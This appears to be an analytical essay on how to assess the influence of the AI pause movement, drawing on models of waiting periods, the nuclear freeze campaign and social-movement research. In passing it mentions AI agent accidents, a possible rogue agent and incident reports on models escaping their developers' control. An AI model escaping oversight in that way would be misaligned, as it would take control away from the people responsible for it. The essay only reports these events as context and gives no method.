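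In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not gain the extra year or two he had hoped pacing might provide.

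Häggström is harsher. He had compared Amodei in his first essay to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the driver slows only to 85. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. With a 14-day wait for each, the total delay would be 84 days, and on Gould and Bostock's reasoning the actual delay would be shorter.

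Restricting the supply of computing power could have a much larger effect. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of time horizons. If horizons had been doubling every six months, they would then double every twelve. An AI system able to do tasks eight times as long, which is three doublings away, would arrive after 36 months instead of 18, a delay of a year and a half without any pause in development. That is an argument for PauseAI's interest in the chip supply.

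### Speeding up and still behind

A movement can slow AI progress even in a year when progress speeds up. Suppose the best model's time horizon doubled last year, from 10 hours to 20, and without a campaign would grow eightfold this year, to 160 hours. Because of the campaign, some data centres open late and companies spend longer testing their models, so the horizon reaches only 80 hours by December. That is still a quadrupling, after a doubling the year before, so a graph of the horizon would show only that progress sped up. But without the campaign, the horizon would have doubled every four months and reached 80 hours in August, so the campaign delayed that capability by four months.

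AI that helps with AI research may be increasing how fast AI would progress without any campaign. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, he added that "progress will still seem fast". So the sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's loss does not prove that the movement had no effect.

A campaigner could say of any rising curve of AI progress that it would have risen faster without the movement. The claim therefore needs specific evidence, such as a training run that a company postponed or a data centre that a council refused, and an estimate of how much the run or data centre would have added to progress.

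Campaigners should be just as careful about treating a flat curve as success. In late 2025, someone who looked only at the loss of OpenAI's models might have credited the 2023 letter with holding the company near GPT-4's level for almost three years. If gw is right, OpenAI spent much of that time trying and failing to scale up pretraining.

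## How much credit the movement can claim

Campaigners tend to take credit when an AI company pauses or a senator proposes a ban, and their critics tend to say they deserve none. Both claims depend on what would have happened without the movement, which nobody can observe.

Credit is especially hard to assign in the case of protest because the same event can cause both the protest and the change. If an alarming new model appears, worried people may march that month while worried engineers inside the company argue for a delay. An onlooker would see a march followed by a delay, even if nobody in the company had noticed the march.

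*Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* (Suh 2012) describes a study of the common belief that the American women's movement had won more support from legislators for women's issues. Sarah Soule and her colleagues tested this belief with data from 1956 to 1979 and concluded that the link was spurious. More women had taken paid jobs, which both strengthened the movement and improved women's position.

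### Tilly's three circles

The sociologist Charles Tilly set out the problem in the last chapter of *How Social Movements Matter* (1999), which he edited with Marco Giugni and Doug McAdam. He drew three overlapping circles for a movement's public demands, the effects of its actions, and the effects of outside events. The circles overlap in four places, and the AI examples here are the most likely fits on present evidence.

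| Cause | Demanded by the movement? | What the overlap means | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The movement alone | Yes | A success it can claim outright | Members of the European Parliament discussed a pause treaty at PauseAI's conference |
| The movement and outside events | Yes | A shared success | Sanders and Casar proposed banning superintelligence after years of campaigning and the attack on Hugging Face |
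| Outside events alone | Yes | A windfall | OpenAI stopped some training after that attack |
| The movement and outside events | No | A shared side effect | Technology investors spend heavily on elections to prevent strict AI laws |

Most of what the movement demands still lies outside all four overlaps, because nobody has granted it.

The diagram cannot settle an argument about credit, because one must judge what caused an event before placing it there. For example, if OpenAI's managers paused partly because they had learned from years of public warnings what a rogue agent might do next, their pause would be a shared success.

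No one can divide the credit into shares that add up to 100 percent. If Sanders would have proposed the bill only with both the campaign and the attack, each gets full credit. If either would have been enough, neither gets any, because removing one would have changed nothing. It is more useful to ask how much more likely the campaign made the result, or how much sooner it made it happen. For example, if the attack alone gave the bill a 30 percent chance of being proposed and the campaign raised that to 50 percent, the campaign added 20 percentage points.

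### Ways to find the cause

Tilly advised researchers to start with a specific theory of how a movement produces an effect. They should then check whether the steps in that theory came first in cases where the effect occurred, and whether the effect followed in cases where the movement took those steps. They should also check each causal link between the steps and the effect, and rule out other explanations.

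Historians usually judge how much credit a movement deserves from documents and testimony. Testimony is the weaker evidence, because politicians prefer to take credit for policy changes themselves, as the sociologist David Meyer notes in *How to Save the World*. He prefers to look for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protests. Company leaders have similar reasons to keep quiet about outside pressure, so Dario Amodei's failure to credit campaigners for Anthropic's delay is only weak evidence that they had no influence. Emails and minutes from before the decision would be much better evidence. Governments often open such records after a few decades, but companies rarely do unless a court makes them.

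Researchers can also compare places with and without a campaign, ideally choosing at random which places get one. For *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan legislators would hear from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. Legislators who heard from constituents were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. PauseAI could run a similar test by having its volunteers first email a randomly chosen half of a list of undecided legislators. This would cost almost nothing, but it would measure the effect on legislators, not on AI training.

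Without random assignment, the places being compared may differ in ways that affect the outcome more than the campaign does. In 1984 New Zealand's new Labour government banned visits by nuclear-armed ships, as protesters had asked, while West Germany's larger movement failed to keep new American missiles out. Meyer's chapter in the book by Giugni and colleagues attributes much of the difference to New Zealand's distance from the front line of the Cold War. A country with no frontier AI company could likewise ban frontier training without giving up much, so its ban would be poor evidence that the same campaign would work in the United States.

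Comparing companies is harder still, because there are only a few leading developers and they all follow the same news. PauseAI's letters and marches also don't show up in a company's accounts, as a consumer boycott does through lost sales. In 1995 Greenpeace called for a boycott of Shell over its plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old North Sea oil installation, in the deep Atlantic. Sales fell, especially in Germany, and Shell gave up the plan within weeks. Even here, Giugni warns, someone else might have persuaded the company.

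The last method is to check whether a movement's apparent effect remains after researchers account for public opinion, which Amenta and colleagues treat as a separate influence on politics. If legislators were simply following voters, the number of protests should no longer predict how legislators vote. But protests may have changed voters' opinions, and then the adjustment would remove part of the movement's real effect. Legislatures have held too few votes on AI to run this test properly. Pew's main measure of concern about AI has barely moved since PauseAI began, so if the group has influenced politicians, it has probably done so by making existing worries more visible.

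A small movement can therefore test its effect on legislators fairly well, but it has to judge its effect on companies from timing, leaked or published documents, and the details of what each company did.

### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign to freeze nuclear weapons is the closest precedent for the movement to pause AI, and historians have had forty years to study it. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The freeze was to be a "mutual, verifiable halt" and a first step towards reductions, according to a ballot question reproduced in Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*. PauseAI's proposed treaty also relies on a mutual halt with inspections, so that neither side has to stop alone.

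The nuclear freeze campaign grew quickly. In November 1980 a freeze won the vote in 30 of the 33 western Massachusetts communities that backed Ronald Reagan for president, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*. Within two years there were active campaigns in every state and two-thirds of congressional districts, according to the National Academies. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear Freeze campaign* reports endorsements from more than 370 city councils by November 1983. The New York rally in June 1982 was at least two thousand times the size of PauseAI's largest march.

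The nuclear freeze movement also won votes. In 1982 nine states and the District of Columbia voted on a freeze, and only Arizona rejected it. Ranney (1983) adds that the question did not bring unusual numbers of voters to the polls. That December Congress held up money for the MX, a new long-range missile. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) calls this the first successful rebellion against a major American weapons programme.

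The House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. It was non-binding, and Reagan's supporters had added a clause that would cancel any freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time (NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*). The Senate never passed it. NATO began deploying new missiles in Europe that autumn, and a year later Reagan won 49 of the 50 states against a Democrat who supported a freeze.

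The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to the freeze that the nuclear freeze campaign wanted. But in 1987 they signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, and in 1991 they agreed to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. For some weapons, this went further than the campaign had asked.

### Who ended the arms race?

Some supporters of disarmament give protesters most of the credit. According to the University of Notre Dame (2025), progress in limiting nuclear arms has usually come from protest and organised advocacy, and the campaigns of the 1980s helped end the arms race.

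The White House records that Maar found are good evidence that the freeze campaign worried Reagan's staff. In April 1982 his national security adviser wrote that the freeze "may be the most important national security opportunity and challenge" of the administration. Another aide recommended adopting the word "freeze" to win over some of the campaign's supporters. *The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement* describes how the White House also formed a group of officials from several departments that spring to counter the campaign. This worry explains why Reagan changed how he talked about nuclear war, but the records are weaker evidence that the campaign changed his plans for weapons.

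Other factors explain the treaties at least as well. Reagan's admirers argue that his military build-up and the missiles in Europe gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain. Some historians emphasise Reagan's hatred of nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, wanted to reduce the burden of military spending and accepted terms that earlier leaders had refused. Soviet and American scientists had also been meeting since the early 1980s, and three of them describe those contacts in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026).

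Meyer's account combines several of these causes. West German protesters demanded that both sides remove their missiles from Europe, and Chancellor Helmut Schmidt took up the idea as the "zero option". Reagan's officials adopted it because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse. When Gorbachev eventually accepted, Reagan could not easily reject his own proposal. In this account, protesters influenced the treaty by changing what the government felt it had to say.

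Reagan announced the zero option in November 1981, four months before members of Congress introduced the freeze resolutions. The American campaign was still fairly small at the time, and the White House was more worried about protests in Europe. Reagan recalled that his secretary of state wanted talks "partly because of concerns in West Germany and European countries" (History News Network). European protesters therefore have a much better claim to credit for the zero option than the freeze campaign does.

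The freeze campaign has a better claim to credit for Reagan's change of tone. In January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took office, Reagan called for new talks and stopped speaking of winnable nuclear wars. Meyer reasonably argues that Gorbachev can't have caused this. But 1984 was an election year, and three months before the change Reagan had watched an advance screening of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas that left him "greatly depressed". The campaign had helped make both the election and the film matter, so its influence is hard to separate from theirs.

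Historians still disagree about how much antinuclear protests influenced Reagan. Lawrence Wittner credits them with pushing him towards the zero option. At a Wilson Center event, a historian and a former arms negotiator accepted the broad argument but disputed important parts of it. A 2018 review of William Knoblauch's *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War* (2017) praises the book for not claiming either that activists forced Reagan into arms control or that they failed.

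In the forum discussion *Efficacy of AI Activism*, one writer guesses that protest had 20 to 40 percent influence on Reagan's shift in language and 5 to 15 percent on the later treaties. Percentages of influence have the problem described above, but the writer is right to give the treaties the lower figure, because there is much better evidence that protest influenced the language than that it influenced the treaties.

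### What the freeze means for AI

The freeze campaign shows that a movement can fail to win its literal demand and still make it harder for a government to carry on as before. But the treaty came five years after the New York rally, and PauseAI may not have that long if superintelligence is as close as many campaigners fear.

The freeze campaign is much weaker evidence that PauseAI will have a similar effect. It had perhaps a thousand times as many active supporters, and it was pressing a president who needed votes, on a subject that two governments had been negotiating about for years. The chief executives of AI companies do not need votes, and their companies earn money from AI, whereas governments did not earn money from their warheads.

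Meyer also describes how a concession can protect what protesters oppose. After the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, governments carried out more tests than before, mostly underground, and public concern faded. If short pauses by companies reassured people while research continued at nearly full speed, campaigners could lose support just as they seemed to be winning.

### Causes of the caution in 2026

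Accidents involving AI agents are the best-supported cause of the pauses of summer 2026. OpenAI's response fits this explanation because it concentrated on security and monitoring. If OpenAI had been responding mainly to PauseAI, it would more likely have offered outside inspections or a say in when training could resume.

People inside the AI companies also feared the technology before the movement began. OpenAI's founders cited safety as a reason for starting the company in 2015, and several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted a more cautious company. People with these concerns would probably have slowed down after a serious accident even if nobody had protested. No accident forced Anthropic's November delay, but there is also little direct evidence that campaigners influenced it.

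The effect of researchers' warnings is the hardest to separate from the movement's own. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, but they had their own audiences and reasons for concern. Counting them as members makes the movement look much more influential. An observer should decide who counts as a member before assigning credit, and use the same definition when assigning blame.

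The 2023 letter may also have contributed less directly to OpenAI's pause. It may have helped bring about the Bletchley summit, where governments pressed companies for safety plans. The next month, OpenAI published its safety framework, which included a promise not to continue developing a model whose risks remained critical. That promise was probably one reason OpenAI paused in 2026. Each of these three steps is plausible, but if each has an even chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only one in eight. The summit's planning papers and OpenAI's drafts of the framework would help test this explanation.

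Campaigners have stronger evidence of influence in Congress, where the data centre bill cites their letter and statement. Accidents gave politicians a reason to act on AI, and campaigners had already written demands that politicians could use. This was a real contribution, though so far it has produced bills but no law that stops training.

### Effects the movement did not want

Warnings that a technology could be enormously powerful may also attract people who want to build it. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", partly by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but DeepMind's founders did meet Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran in 2010.

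ChatGPT had already shown investors that AI could attract millions of users before the open letter calling for a pause came out in March 2023, so the letter probably added little to the race to build AI. Its effect on governments is less clear. An official who hears that superintelligence could decide the future may support a treaty, or may conclude that their own country has to build it first.

Movements also provoke organised opposition. Suh gives the example of the American campaign for abortion rights, whose growth encouraged the movement against abortion. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favour strict AI laws. It chose Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target.

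The pause movement deserves only part of the blame for this. Leading the Future objected mainly to state safety laws, and most of the groups behind those laws did not want a pause. In response to the fund, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Finding out whether all this spending has made strict laws less likely would require a careful comparison of similar races with and without it.

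### Who might take over the public's anger

Some critics fear the movement will stir up public anger that more skilful political actors will exploit. A common example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to protect the public from railway companies. Some historians argue that the railways later used it to limit competition. AI companies could similarly set up a joint safety body, persuade governments to let it decide who may train powerful models, and use it to block rivals while continuing their own work. People might believe they had won a pause when they had helped the largest companies gain a monopoly.

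PauseAI takes seriously the risk that others will take over the movement. It argues that people are becoming angry about AI anyway, and that someone else will direct that anger if there is no organised movement focused on catastrophe. It tries to protect itself by making one clear demand, avoiding party politics, and keeping the power to withdraw permission to use its name from any national group that abandons its principles. When a volunteer suggested guidelines for ethical investment in AI, a colleague who had worked on climate change quickly warned that companies might use them as they had used misleading environmental labels.

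These safeguards protect the organisation better than the cause. PauseAI can expel a local group, but it can't control millions of voters who dislike data centres or fear for their jobs. One of its Australian organisers estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other harms. A participant in the assembly after the London march disputes PauseAI's claim that people there came to support a pause, and recalls that people at each table mostly listed their own concerns.

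Still, the critics sometimes overstate their argument. Any attempt to regulate AI, including private lobbying with no public movement behind it, could end up serving the companies. That risk is a good reason to examine who would control a proposed AI agency and which training runs it would exempt. It would be a reason not to campaign only if the companies were likely to capture the agency and a captured agency were worse than none.

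### How radicals affect moderates

A radical group can make a moderate one look reasonable, or make the whole cause look dangerous. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in experiments about animal rights and climate change. People who read about a group with radical tactics became more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

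A real protest provides similar evidence. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same people before and after. Their paper *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024) reports that people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The researchers could not control who heard about the protest, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments.

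Violence seems to be much riskier. The political scientist Omar Wasow found in *Agenda Seeding* (2020) that peaceful black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s increased white support for the Democrats, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans. Research on strikes is more mixed. Giugni cites one study in which violent strikes in Italy succeeded less often than peaceful ones, and another in which violence in France was associated with success.

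Stop AI is the most obvious radical group in the movement to pause AI. Its blockades of OpenAI's offices could make PauseAI's permitted marches look moderate, but only to people who can tell the groups apart. Many people probably can't, since even PauseAI and PauseAI US have trouble keeping their reputations separate. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a reported threat from a man who had been involved with Stop AI. The group said that he was no longer a member and that it was committed to nonviolence. An attack could harm every group that wants a pause, including those that condemned it.

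Legislators may see PauseAI itself as the radical group. Daniel Didech presented Illinois's safety bill as an alternative to banning AI, and the bill may have been easier to support because some people wanted a ban. The experiments give some reason for caution, because the radical groups that helped moderates did so through their tactics, and PauseAI's tactics are mild. Researchers could test the idea by describing the Illinois law to two groups of voters, telling only one group about the demand for a pause, and comparing support for the law.

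## Whose standard should count, and when to judge

Two people can agree on everything the movement caused and still disagree about whether it succeeded. One might judge it by whether campaigners got what they were working for, and the other by an outside standard, such as whether people are safer or whether AI advanced more slowly.

### Judging a movement by its own aims

The best argument for judging the movement by its own aims is that its members work for it because of those aims. Volunteers give up their weekends because PauseAI says it wants a pause. An organisation that raises money for a stated goal has made something like a promise, and the people who relied on that promise are entitled to ask how far the goal has been met.

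People who judge a group by an outside standard can also fault it for failing at something it never attempted. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI politics newsletter Transformer, recommends a coalition broad enough to turn people's anxiety and anger about AI into political action. But PauseAI deliberately keeps its distance from general hostility to AI, which it finds inflammatory and occasionally violent. A journalist who criticizes the group for not using that anger is disagreeing with its strategy. If nobody can win a pause without those angry people, the criticism is fair, but then PauseAI is also failing by its own standard.

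This standard is weak because a group can choose easy aims. PauseAI US tells donors that it advocates a treaty but can do good without achieving one. It expects most of its impact to come from moving the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider politically acceptable, so that moderate safety measures become more feasible. Saying this in advance is much better than saying it after the treaty has failed, but almost any new AI law would seem to meet this aim.

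Giugni gives three reasons to be wary of the words "success" and "failure". The words imply that a movement is a single actor, although its members often disagree about the goal. They obscure that participants and observers may judge the same action differently. They also make a movement's effects seem more intended than they are.

Even supporters of the same organisation may judge a result differently because they have different goals. A volunteer who joined PauseAI US for the treaty might think Illinois's audit law irrelevant, while a donor who gave money to make moderate laws possible might count it as a success.

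People also disagree about protests they have all seen. In an online argument about PauseAI, one critic cited a video of protesters chanting that Demis Hassabis was reckless as evidence that the group was juvenile. Another reader thought this was pretty tame compared with other protests. The critic had also remembered protesters calling AI executives evil, but conceded that the video did not show it. Watching the video again could correct that mistake, but could not settle the disagreement about how serious campaigners ought to behave.

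Protest can also have effects that nobody intended. In the book by Giugni and colleagues, Donatella della Porta found that protest in Italy and Germany changed public debate about the right to demonstrate and widened the space for political action, which hardly any participant or observer had expected. Anyone who only compared the protesters' demands with later laws would have missed this. Giugni still considers it legitimate to check a movement against its stated goals, but his objections are reasons to look at other results as well.

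### What a movement wins for other people

In a chapter of the same book, the sociologists Edwin Amenta and Michael Young propose judging a movement by the collective goods it wins. These are benefits to a whole group that are hard to withhold from members who took no part. The more a movement gains for the people it claims to represent, the greater its beneficial impact, whether or not anyone adopted its programme.

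The Townsend pension movement failed the usual test because Congress rejected its plan. But Amenta and Young argue that if the movement was responsible for what old people gained from the Social Security Act, it was one of the most influential in American history.

Victories that please only the activists also don't count under their standard. Townsend's followers wanted California's legislature to ask Congress to pass the plan. Such a request pleased them but did not pay anyone a pension. PauseAI's conference at the European Parliament brought the group contacts and legitimacy, which count as collective benefits only if they lead to something for people who did not attend.

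Under this standard, a movement can do more harm than good. In 1934 Upton Sinclair ran for governor of California and promised old people $50 a month. The Townsend movement opposed him because he would not endorse its plan for $200 a month. It helped his conservative opponent, Frank Merriam, who endorsed the plan knowing that this committed him to nothing, and Merriam won. Amenta and Young suggest that the movement may have cost old Californians money, though they do not try to prove it. Campaigners could repeat the mistake with AI by rejecting a candidate who offers compulsory inspections in favour of one who praises a pause but does nothing to bring it about.

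To apply the standard, an observer has to decide who the beneficiaries are. The Townsend movement claimed to help everyone, because it thought pensioners' spending would end unemployment, but Amenta and Young count old people as the main beneficiaries because they would have received the money.

An AI pause has no obvious group of beneficiaries. If it prevented human extinction, everyone would benefit, including the AI executives the movement protests against. Its other effects would be uneven. Workers whose jobs AI threatens would have more time to prepare, and companies with popular models could keep selling them without facing stronger new ones. Investors would lose money, and some patients would die before AI helped find a cure. Future generations may have the most at stake, but we can't ask them what they want.

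Amenta and Young admit that calling something a benefit means deciding what is really in a group's interest. That is fairly easy for a pension, which a researcher can count in dollars. Whether an AI pause is a benefit depends on how dangerous AI is, which people already disagree about.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She also thinks that a society that stopped developing AI would probably start again before long. If she is right, most of the losses from a pause are delays, whereas extinction is permanent. This is a good answer to investors and companies, but a weaker one to a patient who would die during the delay. It also persuades only people who already think the danger is substantial.

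The collective benefits standard is easier to apply to smaller gains. From 2027 anyone will be able to read California's yearly summary of serious AI incidents, and even someone who opposes a pause may want to know whether models are escaping their developers' control. An observer can count the summaries as a benefit without first settling the argument about extinction, although most of the credit belongs to groups that did not ask for a pause.

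### Observers have interests too

An outside standard is not automatically a neutral one. The table describes tendencies, and individuals often depart from them.

| Observer | What they tend to look for | What could bias them |
|---|---|---|
| Funders | What their next donation would change | Investments in AI, or loyalty to groups they already support |
| Journalists | Large crowds, conflict and new developments | A dramatic failure or comeback makes a better story |
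| AI companies | Rules that are predictable and also bind rivals | The cost to their own research and products |
| Political opponents | Whether strict laws pass and whose candidates win | Raising money is easier when the threat looks large |
| Scholars | Lasting changes that the movement caused | Some effects and some movements are easier to study |

Journalists often compare the movement with larger ones. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the climate movement with rallying a patchwork of groups behind a common goal. The comparison is useful, but one critic of PauseAI objects that climate campaigners could rely on a scientific consensus that campaigners against AI do not yet have. If the pause movement's coalition is small, the reason may therefore be more disputed evidence rather than less capable organisers.

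Opponents' failures can be useful evidence. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported in October that Leading the Future, the industry-backed fund set up to discourage AI regulation, had received no new donations in the previous quarter. Meanwhile, funds that support AI safety had become a major force in the elections. That was a bad quarter by the opponents' own standard and good news for regulation, but a candidate who wants safety rules may still oppose a pause.

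Scholars usually have less money at stake, but their methods limit what they find. Giugni and colleagues point out that researchers have focused on policy changes partly because these are easier to measure than cultural changes. Amenta and colleagues note that most studies examine the largest movements and typically find that these movements had influence. Those findings may not apply to a group that brings 150 people to a march.

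Funders' interests are less visible. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that major donors such as Jaan Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI through their investments. If so, a successful pause could shrink the fortunes that pay for AI safety work. This interest doesn't necessarily determine funders' views, since Tallinn helped found the institute that asked for a pause in 2023. But it is a reason to ask what they own before treating their verdicts as impartial.

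### What donors have said about PauseAI

A donor needs to know what more money would change, while a historian may ask what PauseAI has achieved in total. In its 2026 appeal, PauseAI said it needed $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to carry out its growth plan, and about $3.5 million to expand further and run its first paid campaigns. Maxime Fournes, its chief executive, was at least 80 percent confident that with ten times the resources it could build "a large, aligned and effective movement" in under two years.

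*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* drew sharply different replies. One critic refused to donate to PauseAI US while Holly Elmore was associated with it, accusing Elmore of personal attacks on social media. The critic also refused to fund PauseAI as long as it shared the American group's name without explaining how closely the two had once been linked. Another reader then spent some time reading Elmore's posts and found a lot to like. Even the critic had told people with different priorities that donating to PauseAI US made sense for them.

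Other assessments are just as divided. A commenter on *Where I am donating in 2024*, who was seeking funders for a different group, called PauseAI "likely to be net-negative" but found some of its work exciting. A reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* recommended the British group for its record and for its base in London, close to both the government and AI companies. A participant in one of the movement's conferences wrote in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* that PauseAI's strategy was more reasonable than they had expected. People who attend such a conference are probably already sympathetic, though this one reported a change of mind.

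These are mostly judgements of things a donor can see, such as tone, access to politicians and organisation, and none of them measures how much PauseAI has reduced the risk from AI. A refusal to donate can be equally uninformative. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore says that Open Philanthropy, which was one of the largest funders of AI safety, would not support the group "for political reasons". This is only Elmore's account, but if it is accurate, the refusal is little evidence of whether the group's work is effective.

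Better information is scarce. Gates (2026) compiled a donors' guide to these groups, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, and disclosed that the groups had written most of the summaries themselves and that nobody had independently verified their claims. A co-founder of PauseAI's Australian group wrote in reply to the 2026 appeal that the measures used in advocacy are vaguer than those in their day job in IT, and that the group is still working out how to track which of its actions are effective. Anyone considering a gift of $1 million could reasonably ask PauseAI to spend a little of it on an outside evaluation, such as an experiment with randomly chosen legislators.

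### Six months, three years or a generation

When a movement is judged can matter as much as the standard used. The American campaign against alcohol had a clear demand, and by 1920 it had won a constitutional ban. An observer that year could have called it one of the most successful movements in the country's history. In 1933 the states repealed the ban. Yet for decades after the repeal, Americans drank less than they had before the ban, so someone who cared more about how much people drank than about the law might still call the campaign a partial success.

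Anyone who judged the 2023 letter after six months would have missed the company pauses and the proposed ban on superintelligence, which came three years later. Those events count as progress only if they lead to something that lasts.

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that governments usually withdraw concessions once unrest ends, which is a reason to doubt that such gains last. They thought public welfare served to maintain a supply of low-wage workers and restore order, so a concession that protesters celebrate may be the government's way of ending the protest.

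Researchers have tested this argument many times, especially on the riots in American cities in the 1960s. Among the studies that Giugni reviews, one found some evidence that states with more riots added more people to their welfare rolls. Another found that cities responded mainly by spending more on controlling and punishing rioters. A third found that neighbourhoods with riots improved no more than others over the decade. Giugni later concluded that this research does not clearly show whether disruption changes policy or what such changes mean for the movement.

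Observers can judge how secure a concession is without settling that debate, by asking what will happen if nobody takes further action. Amenta and colleagues explain that the benefits of an established policy continue unless somebody acts to stop them. Illinois's audits will begin in 2028 unless legislators change the law, whereas Anthropic's delay will end in January unless the company extends it. Anthropic's earlier promise not to train without adequate safety measures looked more durable, but the company could withdraw it without anyone else's permission.

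Lasting gains are also harder to win. Giugni and colleagues describe a dilemma for movements, which are more likely to win modest policy changes but can alter society more durably by changing its institutions. PauseAI has chosen the harder option of institutional change, because it wants a treaty and an international agency. Early verdicts will therefore tend to be unfavourable even if its strategy is sound, but PauseAI could also use this to excuse a hopeless strategy.

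People who expect dangerous AI soon cannot wait a generation to judge whether the movement has succeeded. Gates, who once ran an advocacy group, thinks the window for slowing AI is probably short and that more funding would be useful within weeks, not months. A verdict in 2050 would come too late to guide those donations. It would also rest on a biased record, because nobody would be left to record a failure that killed everyone.

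Slow gains still have value. Someone who sees a 60 percent chance that AI causes a catastrophe within five years should value a law that would help in year six at 40 percent of what it would otherwise be worth. That person has good reason to favour quicker measures, but a law three times as useful as a quick measure might be the better choice.

### Choosing the test before the result

Forecasting websites such as Metaculus deal with a similar problem by writing resolution rules for their questions, which set out in advance what will count as a yes, by what date and on what evidence. An observer could do the same for a pause.

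Suppose someone had asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind would announce before 2027 that it had paused training its most capable models for safety reasons. The answer would be yes, based on OpenAI's account of its eleven-day halt in September. If the question had required a pause of at least six months, the answer would almost certainly be no. It would also be no if the question had required all three companies to stop together or outside inspectors to confirm the halt. A campaigner and a critic could each choose the wording that suited them afterwards, but neither could have been sure in January which wording that would be.

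Even experienced forecasters often leave such details open at first. For a strategy meeting in October 2026, Chen asked how likely it was that Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers would suffer a drastic fall in valuation or revenue, "say, 80%", within two years. Such a crash could slow AI more than any pause so far, without any help from campaigners. But the question would need more precise wording before anyone could score it, because a company's valuation can collapse while its revenue grows, and the question doesn't specify how many companies would have to fall.

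Fournes's forecast has the same problem, because he did not define "large", "aligned" or "effective". PauseAI could define a large movement as one with 50,000 paying members and an effective one as one that has persuaded a major government to propose treaty talks. It has been more specific about failure. The 2026 appeal lists warning signs for five ways the movement could go wrong, such as news coverage that portrays its members as Luddites or national groups that drift from its core values. The threshold for violence is clear, since PauseAI promises to publicly disown anyone who advocates it, but the appeal does not specify how much drift would be too much.

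Precise rules can still measure the wrong thing. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to cause shortages, bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals would rise over ten years. Adjusted for inflation, all five prices fell, and Ehrlich paid. Later researchers calculated that he would have won in most other ten-year periods of the century. Both men had accepted the rules, but the result depended heavily on the starting date, and metal prices were only a rough guide to whether people would run short of what they needed.

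A question about an AI pause would have similar gaps. A "yes" answer would not show that the movement caused the pause or that the pause made anyone safer. If the question specified a pause "for safety reasons", the judge would have to rely largely on the company's word. A list written in advance would omit consequences that nobody foresaw. Campaigners might pursue whatever the rules reward, such as a six-month halt that achieves little.

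Several questions with different dates would reduce these problems, especially if supporters and opponents of a pause wrote them together. One could be whether any government with a leading AI company under its jurisdiction will have the legal power to stop a training run by the end of 2027. Another could be whether a government will have used that power by the end of 2030, with inspectors confirming the halt. A separate panel could then examine what caused each result and which effects the questions didn't cover.
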